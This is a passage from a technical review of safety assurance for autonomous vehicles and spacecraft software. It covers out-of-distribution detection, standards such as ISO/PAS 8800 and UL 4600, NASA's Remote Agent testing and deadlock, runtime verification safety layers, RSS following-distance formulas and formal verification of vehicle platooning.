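*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), helps to explain this result by distinguishing inputs outside the operational design domain from inputs inside it that the network has not learned properly. The road worker belongs to the second group, because he was one of the people SMIRK had to protect, but the check treated him like a cube. Hodge and colleagues also point out that an unfamiliar situation isn't necessarily unsafe, so a vehicle needs a sensible response as well as a detector. SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver when it meets anything unfamiliar, which is reasonable for a traffic cone but dangerous for a person.

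The opposite error is also possible, because a completely different kind of object can have a familiar shape or texture. Unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the training data remain an unsolved problem for these detectors in general. Hodge and colleagues note that SMIRK's method is less accurate near the edge of the training data. Engineers can improve it by also measuring how far the compressed version of an image lies from those of the training images. In one comparison that Hodge and colleagues cite, no method performed best on every data set and network.

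They also criticise researchers who treat the accuracy of such a detector as a measure of safety. A detector that is right 99% of the time may still cause serious accidents in the other 1%, and most studies measure its effect on the network's output but not on the vehicle. They recommend giving the detector its own numerical targets, including a limit on false alarms. SMIRK's limits applied to the two networks combined and were loose enough to hide what happened to the road worker.

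### What the standards require

ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, has many of the same requirements as AMLAS. Developers must trace each requirement for the AI system to a vehicle requirement or to a known cause of failure. They must analyse how gaps in the data could make the system unsafe, set a pass mark for every test, and test the AI system again inside the vehicle. They must tell the engineers responsible for the vehicle about any conditions in which the AI system does not meet its requirements.

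*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British Standards Institution, works through the example of a stop-sign detector. Hawkins also co-wrote AMLAS, so it is unsurprising that the example matches it closely. The detector must find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, with a limit on false detections.

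Hawkins combines these into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score rises when a detector finds more signs, marks them more accurately and raises fewer false alarms. A detector that never raised a false alarm but found only 90% of the signs would score about 0.90, so it would meet the combined target and fail the 95% requirement. Hawkins states that developers must show that the combined target satisfies the original requirements, but the published example doesn't include this calculation.

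The example used about 52,000 images of German roads, although the car is meant for the UK. The developers removed signs that Britain doesn't use and added artificial rain, fog and glare. But Germans drive on the right, so most signs will be on the opposite side of the picture from where they would appear on a British road. In tests with artificial haze, the chosen network kept its score above 0.90 up to the middle of the haze scale. If real fog can be thicker than that, the engineers may have to forbid the car from driving in it.

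UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers the whole vehicle and applies when no human supervises the driving, so SMIRK would fall outside it. The standard requires a safety case that covers the vehicle's whole life, including maintenance and updates, and lists hazards and common mistakes that the developer must consider. It also requires an independent assessment and measurements after release to check that the claims still hold. It does not set a minimum score for a detector or a number of test miles. Philip Koopman, who led its drafting, wanted developers to justify their own limits. Some regulators now require safety cases by law.

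### When there is no separate detector

In SMIRK, engineers can count how many pedestrians the detector misses. An end-to-end system may never produce a list of pedestrians, so engineers may be unable to check whether it meets a requirement to find 93% of them. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* with Wayve, a London company that develops such systems. One author works at Wayve, and the others are at the University of Warwick.

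They divide the safety case by the work of developing the vehicle instead of by its parts. The top level has three phases: setting requirements, testing, and monitoring after release. Each phase splits into the steps of its development process, and every step gets six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. For simulation testing, for example, engineers would ask whether the testers are properly trained, whether the simulator is accurate and whether they are measuring the right things. The team enters the answers in spreadsheets, from which software can draw the final diagrams. This should make the safety case easier to update when the system changes.

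The framework builds on Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that makes each step in an argument explicit. One kind of step, called "concretion", replaces a vague claim with a precise one. SMIRK's team did this when they turned "brake for pedestrians" into "find 93% of them within 80 metres". Under Assurance 2.0, they would also have to justify replacing the first claim with the second.

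When engineers can't divide a network into parts, they can still examine the stages of its development. But a careful process can still produce a network that drives badly, so most of the direct evidence about an end-to-end system has to come from tests of the whole vehicle. The framework can show where that evidence belongs in the safety case, but not whether there is enough of it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) develops templates for a newer design, vision-language-action models, which combine images, language and driving decisions.

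### Objections and replies

People who write a safety case usually want to show that their system is safe, so they tend to look for evidence that it is. Chen and colleagues note that engineers sometimes write the argument to document decisions they have already made. Assurance 2.0 tries to counter this by having writers record "defeaters", which are specific reasons a claim might be false. They must then answer each one or openly accept the remaining risk.

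A useful defeater for SMIRK would have been that the check might reject real people in unfamiliar clothes. To answer it, the team would have had to compare results for each type of pedestrian, and the figures for the road worker would have stood out. But authors can fill the list with doubts they already know how to answer. Chen and colleagues count the practical handling of defeaters and confirmation bias among the method's remaining weaknesses.

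A finished diagram can also make a safety case look more complete than it is. SMIRK's diagram shows evidence under every claim, but not how strong that evidence is. Similarly, a team can fill in all six headings in the Wayve study and still miss a hazard.

Independent review is the usual remedy, and SMIRK had plenty of it. Engineers from several organisations formally inspected the requirements and the data specification, a separate company led the verification, and Borg and colleagues submitted the safety case to a journal for peer review. The mismatch between the 1% and 3% limits is still in the paper. The formal inspections could hardly have caught it, because they didn't cover the test results. Publishing everything did help, since anyone can now compare the two figures. Carmakers may be reluctant to publish as much. Borg and colleagues report that even for a simulated car, their industrial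 partners were very wary of putting their names to anything that might imply legal liability.

The thresholds are harder to defend. The 93% target came from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the four-second warning time came from an earlier braking system. The team checked the warning time against braking distances and the 93% target in trials of SMIRK. But showing that a system can reach a target doesn't show that the target is safe enough. SMIRK's targets are also hard to reconcile with each other. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 7% of pedestrians would fail about 4% of the five-frame sequences, four times the written limit.

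*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of AMLAS, describes a better way to set a target. Engineers first decide how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They divide this by the number of signs the car will pass in that distance. If it passes 500 signs and may miss one, the limit is 0.2% per sign. They then work out how many frames the car needs to recognise each sign. Anyone who disagrees with the target can see which assumption to challenge. The number of misses allowed is still a judgement about acceptable risk, and the paper lists the choice of precise metrics among the questions AMLAS leaves open.

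### What to redo after retraining

AMLAS keeps the evidence for each stage separate, which makes it easier to see what an update affects. The work needed to update SMIRK's safety case would depend on what the developers changed.

| Change | Evidence they can keep | Evidence they must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the detector on the same images | hazards, requirements and data checks | training records, all tests of the detector, tests of the complete system |
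| Add new training images | hazards and requirements | all of the above, plus the data checks and the check for unfamiliar inputs |
| Allow driving at night | very little | all six stages, starting with the hazards |

Even the smallest of these changes affects more than the test scores. The detector reports a pedestrian when its confidence is above 0.448, a value the team chose for that network to keep false detections within the limit. A retrained network would need a new value. The log of known errors would also be out of date, because the new network may fail on different people. Paterson and colleagues apply the whole deployment stage to every update, so the developers would have to test the complete system again.

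New training images also affect the autoencoder, because it flags inputs that differ from the training data. If the developers added images of the road worker to the detector's training set but didn't retrain the autoencoder, the detector might recognise him more reliably, but the autoencoder would still reject him.

Adding him to the training data would also mean that his pictures were no longer independent evidence, because verification images must not influence training. The developers would need pictures of a different road worker to find out whether the detector had learned to recognise road workers in general or just that one. The same problem arises more gradually if they retrain after every disappointing result and test on the same images each time. The scores will rise, partly because the developers are fitting the network to those images.

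Most of the repeat work for SMIRK would take little effort because scripts generate the images. A real car would need new recordings and track tests, and someone would have to check whether the new results still support the argument. A safety case can also go out of date even if the software hasn't changed, because cars on the road may reveal a hazard it left out. AMLAS mainly covers networks that developers train away from the vehicle, and it does not yet provide continuous assurance while a system is in use.

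## Plans made on the move: a spacecraft in 1999 and a road car in 2020

SMIRK decides only whether to brake. A planner combines many decisions into a plan, and most of its plans don't exist yet when engineers write its safety case. Engineers can test a sample of plans before release, or they can have the vehicle check each new plan before acting on it. NASA relied mainly on testing for Remote Agent, software that controlled the Deep Space 1 probe in two sessions in May 1999. Two decades later, researchers in Munich built a system that checks every plan for a road car.

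### Testing a planner with billions of possible inputs

Mission controllers usually send a spacecraft a timed list of commands. They gave Remote Agent goals instead, such as photographing asteroids for navigation or running the ion engine, and it worked out the commands on board. Its planner arranged the goals into a timetable, and a second program, the executive, carried it out. If a fault made the plan impossible, the executive put the spacecraft into a safe idle state and asked for a new plan. The planner typically had one to four hours to produce it, because Deep Space 1 could idle indefinitely without harm.

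A planner can fail by producing a wrong plan or by producing none in the time allowed. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes how the team looked for both kinds of failure. The team described the planner's input with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the state of the camera and how long the spacecraft takes to turn. Using only two to ten values for each parameter still gave about 30 billion combinations, some of them impossible in practice, and the team ran just under 300 of them.

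They chose about half of those cases so that every pair of values occurred together at least once, as the SMIRK team later did with its 25 scenes. This takes few tests because a single case with 20 parameters covers 190 pairs. But when such a case fails, it differs from a working case in so many ways that the cause is hard to find. They therefore added a second set of cases, each changing only one value in a plan known to work.

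One program checked whether the planner had finished in time. Another checked each plan against a list of rules that spacecraft engineers had reviewed in plain English. People still had to work out why a case had failed. A full round of testing took nearly six working weeks, and about half of that effort went on updating the tests to match changes in the planner's inputs.

The two sets of cases found 88% of the known faults that led to wrong or missing plans. That figure excludes any fault that nobody found. One fault that the cases missed depended on three values at once: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation photographs, and the length of the turn towards the first asteroid. Testing every pair of values cannot reliably catch a fault like that.

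Two months before the flight, the project's managers ruled out some of the planned activities, and the team cut its main scenario from six days to two. The shorter timetable had less slack, so the planner more often ran out of time before finding a plan. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that it was too late to redo the whole test suite, so the team concentrated on the moments when the spacecraft might need a new plan. They identified by hand 25 moments when the plan's structure would change, tested 88 start times at or between them, and found two more bugs. They also calculated that the planner would find no plan at about 0.5% of possible start times, and wrote procedures for that case.

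These tests worked, in that the planner made no errors in flight, although the executive did fail. The planner even solved a slightly different problem from the one the team had rehearsed, because the file of asteroid targets on the spacecraft didn't match the one on the ground.

### The deadlock

In 1997, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had examined part of the executive with a model checker called SPIN. A model checker explores every state that a simplified model of a program can reach. If the program runs several tasks at once, the checker tries every order in which they could take turns. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the group spent 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. SPIN then searched each version of the model in 20 seconds or less. The group found five errors, four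 of them caused by tasks interrupting each other at a bad moment.

One of the errors was in a task that was supposed to sleep until something changed on the spacecraft:

1. The task checks a counter, sees that nothing has changed, and decides to sleep.
2. Before it falls asleep, another task signals a change.
3. The first task goes to sleep anyway and misses the signal.

The remedy is to stop other tasks from running between the check and the sleep. The group recommended this, but programmers later made the same mistake in another part of the executive, and nobody ran a model checker on that part. In the new code, two tasks each relied on a signal from the other to wake. If one missed a signal, it never sent the signal that the other was waiting for, and both slept forever in what is called a deadlock.

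About 20 hours into the flight experiment, Remote Agent did not switch off the ion engine as planned. Ground controllers noticed at around 7 a.m. on 18 May. The spacecraft was otherwise healthy. The team stopped the experiment and found the cause by late afternoon.

Through ground testing, the team had found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months, but this one never appeared. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, quotes a developer as saying that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth. By the formula RAND used for road miles, 3,000 runs without a particular fault show with 95% confidence only that it occurs in fewer than one run in 1,000. Even that assumes that tasks take turns in flight as they do on the ground, but their timing is sensitive to small differences in the computer and its workload.

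The Ames group then gave itself a weekend to find the error without help from the flight team. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The rest, without knowing what looked suspicious, built a model of those lines, and the model checker found the deadlock. The test was only partly blind, because the group had heard that the problem involved communication between the planner and the executive, and some members recognised the pattern from 1997. The exercise shows that model checking can quickly confirm a suspicion about a small piece of code, which is easier than finding an unsuspected fault in a large program.

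The flight team wrote a patch, but mission managers decided not to send it, because nobody had tested it enough and the deadlock was unlikely to recur. On 21 May the unpatched software ran for another six hours and completed the remaining objectives. Before the flight, a review board had rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes to the software, including six of the last ten, because each change would have required new tests. Leaving a rare fault in place was sensible for a six-hour experiment, but in a large robotaxi fleet, a fault that appears once in several thousand trips could appear every day.

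### Checking each plan before the car drives it

A car cannot wait an hour for a new plan, because at 50 km/h it travels 14 metres every second and its surroundings change continually. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020), a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), describes a safety layer between the planner and the steering and brakes. The planner can be any program that proposes a path. The safety layer only has to deal with the car's current situation, whereas the proofs about ACAS Xu covered a whole range of situations in advance.

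In each planning cycle, the layer does the following:

1. It calculates everywhere that each nearby road user could lawfully be at each moment over the next few seconds.
2. It finds how far the car could follow the proposed path and still have a safe way out.
3. It plans a fallback path that leaves the proposed path by that point and avoids all the places from step 1. The fallback must end with the car stopped somewhere safe or following another vehicle at a safe distance.
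4. If it finds a fallback in time, it lets the car drive the first part of the proposed path. Otherwise, the car takes the fallback from the previous cycle.

Engineers call the places in step 1 a reachable set. Suppose a pedestrian is walking at 1.5 metres per second and can speed up or slow down by at most 0.6 metres per second squared, one of the limits Pek uses. After one second, the pedestrian will be between 1.2 and 1.8 metres further along. After two seconds, the range is 1.8 to 4.2 metres, which is four times as wide. The layer adds sideways movement, the size of the person and any uncertainty in the sensor readings, then removes places that the pedestrian could reach only by breaking traffic rules.

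These sets grow so quickly that the layer can seldom approve a whole path. TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles* describes a look-ahead of three to six seconds. To keep the calculation fast, the software uses simplified models of road users that can move more freely than real ones, which makes the sets somewhat too large. This makes the car cautious, but sets that were too small could cause a crash.

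#### Why safety carries over to the next cycle

Suppose the car is on an approved stretch of path and has a fallback stored in memory. If the layer approves the next path, the car gets a new stretch and a new fallback. If the layer rejects the path, runs out of time or receives nothing because the planner has crashed, the car takes the stored fallback. That fallback is still safe because the layer planned it to avoid every lawful movement other road users could make, including any they have made since. It ends in a state where the car can safely remain for as long as the layer takes to approve a new path.

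In both cases, a car that is safe in one cycle is safe in the next. The car begins the journey parked in a safe place, so by induction it is safe in every cycle. Pek calls this "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules written into the layer.

#### Tests on a track and in recorded traffic

In August 2018, Pek's team made 127 test runs with a BMW 7-series on a closed track, using foam dummies and simulated road users as obstacles. For some runs, the researchers wrote a planner that swerved and changed speed at random. In one of these runs, the planner accelerated towards a foam car. The safety layer let the BMW continue for seven seconds, until the last moment when it could still stop safely, and then braked it to a standstill just short of the foam car.

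The team couldn't safely stage heavy traffic, so they recorded real traffic around Munich and ran the safety layer on the recordings.

| Scene | What happened |
|---|---|
| Left turn across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane | The layer rejected the turn for about three seconds, until a cyclist had passed, then approved it ahead of the oncoming cars |
| Lane change in dense traffic | The first fallback led back to the original lane, but the car completed the change without needing it |
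| Pedestrian who crosses the road while looking at a phone | The layer rejected the proposed path and slowed the car, which sped up again once he had crossed |

The car made a new plan every 600 milliseconds, and the layer's calculations took an average of 177 milliseconds on a laptop processor. The layer also prevented collisions in the left turn and pedestrian scenes when the researchers used a planner that ignored all other road users.

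The other road users in a recording can't react to the car, so these tests don't show how people would respond to its hesitation. Under the layer's traffic rules, pedestrians don't cross in front of passing cars. In the pedestrian scene, the researchers themselves switched off that rule for the man while he was still on the pavement, so that the layer would allow for him stepping out. Pek suggests that another program could make this decision, but it would have to guess people's intentions, which the method was meant to avoid.

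### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

Pek's safety layer resembles an older design called Simplex, which combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify with a simpler one that engineers have verified. A switching rule keeps the complex controller in charge as long as the simpler one could still take over safely.

The rule has to switch to the simple controller while the car can still stop in time. Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second towards a stationary queue, and the simple controller can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The car needs 50 metres to stop. But if the rule runs only every tenth of a second, the complex controller could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared between checks. The car would travel another 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second, from which it needs 51.5 metres to stop. The rule therefore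 has to switch when the gap falls below 53.5 metres, because the car could hit the queue if the switch came at 50.

Simplex was partly a way to make updates safe. A survey, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), lists an early paper whose title calls Simplex an architecture for "safe online control system upgrades". Engineers can install a new complex controller without fully verifying it, because the simple controller and the switching rule stay the same. Deep Space 1 had a cruder version of this protection, since ground controllers or the spacecraft's own fault protection could shut off Remote Agent with a single command. Aircraft engineers have put similar limits on controllers that learn in flight.

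Unlike basic Simplex, Pek's method calculates a new fallback for each situation, so the fallback can include swerving as well as braking. Both methods rely on the fallback working when it is needed.

### A formula for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, states some of these assumptions as formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. They wanted a minimum standard that every self-driving car would have to meet and that outsiders could check. Its best-known rule gives the smallest safe gap between two cars in the same lane:

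$$d = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

The rear car travels at speed *v<sub>r</sub>* and the front car at *v<sub>f</sub>*. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at *b<sub>f</sub>*. The rear car accelerates at *a* during its reaction time *ρ*, which is the worst thing it could do, and then brakes at *b<sub>r</sub>*, a rate it can always achieve. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance the front car covers.

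Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The rear car has a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 3 metres per second squared and brakes at 4. The front car can brake at 8. By the end of the reaction time the rear car has reached 21.5 metres per second, so the calculation is:

$$d = 20(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(3)(0.5)^2 + \frac{21.5^2}{2(4)} - \frac{20^2}{2(8)} = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 - 25 \approx 43 \text{ metres}$$

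The rear car covers 43 metres in just over two seconds, so the result is close to the two-second rule. Most of the gap comes from the assumption that the front car can brake twice as hard as the rear car. If the rear car could also brake at 8 metres per second squared, the safe gap would be only 14 metres. A manufacturer can therefore shorten the gap by assuming better brakes, so a regulator would need to check the assumed braking rate as carefully as the formula.

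*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that cars obeying the RSS rules for driving in a lane do not collide. The project also generated code from the proved model in steps that preserve the proof. The Remote Agent group had no such link between its model and the spacecraft's code, because people had simplified and translated the code by hand. Pek's safety layer also lacks this link, since the thesis proves that the mathematical method is safe, but nobody has verified the C++ and Python programs that ran in the car.

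### Where the guarantee stops

#### Objects that perception misses

The safety layer takes its list of objects from the car's perception software. It allows for uncertain measurements and adds hypothetical road users at the edge of the sensors' view in case someone is about to appear. But if the perception software misses a pedestrian in plain view, the layer will approve a path through that person on the basis of a formally correct proof.

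The method can also fail if an object is mislabelled, because the layer applies different rules and speed limits to cars, bicycles and pedestrians. Uber's software in Tempe assumed that a bicycle would travel along the road, and a reachable set based on the assumption that cyclists obey traffic law might contain the same mistake.

#### People who break the rules

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as a set of rules that would lead to no accidents if all cars followed them. Pek's guarantee similarly depends on other road users obeying traffic rules, although the layer allows for cars travelling 20% over the speed limit. When the layer detects that someone has broken a rule, it stops assuming that the person will obey that rule. By then the stored fallback may already be unsafe, because the layer planned it on the assumption that nobody would be where that person is.

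Some of the physical limits are optimistic too. With deceleration limited to 0.6 metres per second squared, a pedestrian needs 2.5 seconds to stop from walking pace. Most people can stop within a step or two, and a child can break into a run much faster than that limit allows. A real pedestrian could therefore leave the reachable set without breaking any law.

Allowing for everything a pedestrian could physically do would cover all unlawful behaviour, but a car could then hardly pass anyone on a pavement. Some newer designs instead use statistics on how pedestrians actually move, which covers some unlawful behaviour but replaces the guarantee with a probability that depends on the data.

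#### Slippery roads and imperfect steering

In the RSS example, suppose the rear car's tyres are worn and it can brake at only 3 metres per second squared instead of 4. It would then need a gap of 62 metres instead of 43. If it kept to 43 metres, it would hit the stationary front car at about 39 km/h. An error that affects both cars matters less, because the front car also takes longer to stop. If both lost a quarter of their braking, the safe gap would be 54 metres.

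The car also has to follow the fallback accurately. In Pek's track tests, the BMW was at one point 2.25 metres from its planned position during a swerve around a foam pedestrian. It avoided the dummy, but an error that large could cause a collision in a narrower street. Pek proposes building fallbacks from a library of short manoeuvres with known error limits. In an early trial, the added margins were so wide that the car's possible positions in one swerve extended beyond the edge of the road.

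#### Too much caution

A safety layer that intervenes constantly would be useless in traffic. To measure how often theirs would intervene, Pek's team recorded a person driving a 17 km route around Munich and later checked, for each moment, whether the car would have been safe if the driver had held the same course. In the recording with the most interventions, which lasted 21 minutes, the layer rejected the course in 101 of 6,157 checks. That is 1.6% of the checks, or nearly five rejections a minute, although some came in quick succession from the same event.

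| Reason for rejection | Checks |
|---|---|
| **Justified** | **47** |
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 |
| Very uncertain sensor data | 18 |
| Pedestrian stepping into the road | 3 |
| **Unnecessary** | **54** |
| Layer did not know the right-of-way rules | 33 |
| Calculation failed for unknown reasons | 14 |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 |

The last row describes a single event, in which a vehicle ahead turned into a car park that wasn't on the map. The layer could no longer determine where that vehicle was allowed to go, so it treated almost any path as possible. The layer would have slowed the car from 49 to 32 km/h in less than two seconds, which could surprise a driver behind.

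Pek replies that better maps and more traffic rules would remove many of the unnecessary interventions, and that developers shouldn't endanger people to make driving smoother. In the TUM article, Matthias Althoff, who supervised the thesis, says that the safety module caused no loss of driving performance in simulation. Pek's point about maps and rules is convincing for the 33 cases in which the layer didn't know who had right of way. It doesn't help with the 26 in which the human driver followed too closely, because if a car always leaves a lawful gap in dense traffic, other drivers will pull into that gap.

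Passengers may not mind the interventions. Pek's team had 31 people try an adaptive cruise control system in a driving simulator, with and without the safety layer. They felt significantly safer with the layer in four of five scenarios, and significantly more comfortable in three. But the comparison favoured the layer, because the version without it reacted only to the vehicle directly ahead, while the version with it also received warnings of cars cutting in.

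#### When stopping is dangerous

Deep Space 1 could safely do nothing, but a stopped car may be in danger, for example on a railway crossing. Pek's method can exclude places where the car must not stop. In the left-turn scene, every fallback had to end before or after the junction. Pek leaves it to lawmakers and manufacturers to agree on which places to exclude. Stopping in a live traffic lane also relies on the drivers behind keeping their distance, as the layer's rules require.

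Sometimes the car has no room to stop. Pek describes a simulated car travelling at 20 metres per second when a slower one cuts in 15 metres ahead and brakes hard. The car has 0.15 seconds to start swerving into the next lane. If something is blocking that lane, the car can avoid a crash only by using the hard shoulder, where driving is normally illegal. Pek recommends changing the traffic rules to allow this in emergencies.

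During the recorded drive in Munich, a pedestrian stepped into the road and the layer could not find a new fallback that stopped the car within its lane. The driver steered slightly into the oncoming lane to go round the pedestrian. *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering* (Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a car designed for this kind of situation, with one planner for the general route and a second that updates more often and handles urgent manoeuvres. Swerving gives the car more ways to avoid a collision, but the software must be right about what is in the space the car swerves into.

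### Putting a learned planner under the safety layer

The main attraction of this design for developers is that they could retrain the planner as often as they liked. Pek argues that only the safety layer needs certification, because it checks every path, whichever program produced it. If that is right, updating the planner cannot undermine the safety evidence, although it does undermine a record of test miles.

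Pek's team tried this with a program that had learned to change lanes by reinforcement learning. It drove on a simulated three-lane motorway with about 50 other vehicles, in ten runs of just over eight minutes. With the safety layer limiting it to safe manoeuvres, it never crashed, and it averaged 17.3 metres per second against a target of 19.5. When the researchers repeated the runs with the layer switched off, the program crashed in nine of the ten, once after 30 seconds.

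This is good evidence for the safety layer but a reason for concern about the planner. The researchers had trained the planner with the layer switched on, so it never had to learn to avoid collisions. Pek counts this as an advantage because it makes training faster. But it also leaves the car with only one defence against a crash. If the layer had a fault, the car would be relying on a planner that had not learned to avoid other cars. A developer could guard against this by also testing each new planner with the layer switched off, and by treating a rise in interventions as a fault.

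Pek's safety layer also needs a proposed path to check and a list of surrounding objects. An end-to-end system may provide neither, so its developers would have to make it output a path and run separate perception software to list the objects. The two systems would sometimes detect different objects on the road. If developers trained both on the same images, both systems might also miss the same pedestrian.

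Zheng and colleagues' advice on foundation models points to a similar design, with proofs for the conventional parts and monitoring for the rest. The perception software behind the monitor remains the hard part. When developers retrain it, the proof about the safety layer still holds, but it assumes that the list of objects is complete, so they have to test the perception software again to check that assumption.

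## Many vehicles together: a verified platoon and a robotaxi fleet in a power cut

Pek's safety layer protects one car and treats everyone else on the road as traffic to avoid. Vehicles that work as a group need further evidence because they form a multi-agent system, in which the joint behaviour of several decision-makers depends on how they interact. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) studied an orderly example, the platoon, in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*. A professional drives the first vehicle, and the others follow automatically, about five metres apart.

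### Joining and leaving a platoon

The vehicles exchange radio messages, and software in the lead vehicle decides who may join or leave. A car joins the middle of the platoon in six steps:

1. The newcomer sends the leader a request that names the place it wants.
2. If the platoon has room, the leader tells the car that will be behind the newcomer to drop back and open a gap of about 17 metres.
3. When that car reports that the gap is open, the leader sends the newcomer an agreement.
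4. The newcomer's human driver changes lane.
5. The newcomer's software takes over the speed and closes up. Within 20 metres of the car ahead, it takes over the steering too, and tells the leader that it has joined.
6. The leader tells the car behind to close its gap to about five metres, then confirms to the newcomer that it is a member.

To leave the platoon, a car requests permission from the leader and drops back from the car ahead. It then returns control of speed and steering to its driver, who changes lane.

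The order of these messages matters because if the newcomer changed lane before step 3, it might move into a gap about as long as itself.

### Checking the decisions

In each car, ordinary feedback controllers hold the speed and the lane, and a separate program called an agent decides what to do next. Chance and colleagues gave simulated pedestrians goals in order to generate tests, but here the agent is the software under test. It stores goals, "beliefs" (facts it has received from sensors and messages) and plans. Each plan applies to one goal and one set of beliefs. These are the plans for joining, slightly simplified:

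| Beliefs of an agent whose goal is to join | Plan |
|---|---|
| The leader has not agreed yet | Send a request and wait |
| The leader has agreed, but the car has not changed lane | Start the lane change |
| The car is in the right lane but too far back | Switch on automatic speed control |
| The car is close enough to the one ahead | Switch on automatic steering |
| Both controllers are on | Tell the leader and wait for confirmation |

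Kamali and colleagues checked this program with AJPF, a model checker for agents of this type. Unlike SPIN, which needed a hand-simplified model of Remote Agent, AJPF works directly on the agent's code, the same code that drives the car in the researchers' simulator. Two small stand-ins replace everything outside the agent, one sending messages from the other vehicles and the other reporting what the car has done. AJPF tried every combination of these inputs, which took about 12 hours.

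The researchers proved these properties, among others:

- Without the leader's agreement, the car never starts to change lane.
- The automatic speed control never comes on before the car has changed lane.
- The automatic steering never comes on before the car is close enough to the one ahead.
- Without permission to leave, the car never gives control back to its driver.
- A car that asks to join and receives an agreement eventually starts to change lane.

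The last property is there because a platoon that never let anyone in would satisfy all the others.

### Checking the delays

AJPF can't handle timing, and it is too slow to check several cars at once. Kamali and colleagues therefore built a second model by hand from timed automata, with a leader and three followers. A timed automaton is a diagram of the states a system can be in, with clocks that limit when it may move between them. In this model, a lane change takes 15 to 25 seconds. If the newcomer hasn't reported back within the longest time its steps should take, the leader tells the car behind to close the gap.

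The model checker Uppaal verified the properties of this model in less than three seconds. The leader never agrees to a request to join until the car behind has made room. When a vehicle asks to join in front of a car, that car always opens a gap, and the leader always orders the gap closed afterwards. Joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds, and leaving takes between 30 and 50.

Those two time ranges don't match the published delays, which are 5 to 15 seconds for opening or closing a gap, 15 to 25 for changing lane and 5 to 15 for closing up. A joining car waits for two changes of gap, one lane change and one closing-up, which take 30 to 70 seconds in total. By the same arithmetic, leaving should take 20 to 40 seconds. Both published ranges would be right if changing a gap took 15 to 25 seconds, so the paper may contain a misprint, or the model may have used a different number. The proof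 applies only to the numbers in the model, so an engineer would have to find out what they were before reusing it.

Kamali and colleagues also proved that both sets of results hold for the complete system. The proof works only if no single requirement mixes beliefs with time. They can check that a car finishes within five seconds and that it believes it has started, but not that it believes it will finish within five seconds.

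### What the proofs assume

The agent's decisions are correct only relative to its beliefs. If a faulty sensor reports that the car has changed lane when it hasn't, the agent will switch on automatic speed control in the wrong lane, and every property on the list will still hold. Pek's safety layer has the same weakness when perception misses a pedestrian.

The researchers left the feedback controllers to conventional control engineering. They also assumed that the leader handles one request at a time and that cars always open a gap on schedule, though a car may fail to change lane in time.

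The assumptions about messages are more worrying. Kamali and colleagues planned two procedures for late messages, one to keep the platoon safe during a short delay and another to break it up after a long delay. Adding them made the agent so complex that AJPF could no longer verify any property, so the verified program contains neither. If a newcomer is already in the gap but its message to the leader is lost, the leader's timer runs out and the leader orders the car behind to close up. Only that car's distance control, which the study didn't verify, then prevents a collision.

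This division of the software does make updates easier. If engineers replace the steering controller, the 12-hour proof about the agent still holds, but they need to measure the new delays and repeat the three-second check. If they change one of the agent's plans, they have to repeat the 12-hour proof and also correct the hand-built model.

### Three layers of evidence

*Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) proposes dividing an autonomous system into three layers and certifying each in a suitable way. The platoon study, which Michael Fisher also worked on, fits this framework well.

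The reactions layer contains fast feedback control, such as keeping a car in its lane. The rules layer applies explicit rules, such as traffic law or the platoon's protocol. The principles layer handles broader aims and priorities, which matter when the rules conflict or don't address the situation. In the platoon, conventional methods cover the reactions layer and model checking covers the rules layer.

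The study hardly addresses the principles layer. Its written requirement lets a car leave the platoon without permission in an emergency, but the property the researchers checked has no such exception. Somebody would have to define an emergency and prove that the agent breaks the normal rule in every emergency and at no other time.

Fisher and colleagues also argue that certifiers sometimes need to know both what a system did and why. A car may exceed the speed limit because it has the wrong limit stored, or because speeding up briefly is the only way to avoid a crash. An investigator could tell which reason applied if the car's software agent chose its plans based on recorded beliefs and goals, but an end-to-end system keeps no such record.

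### Safe cars that block one another

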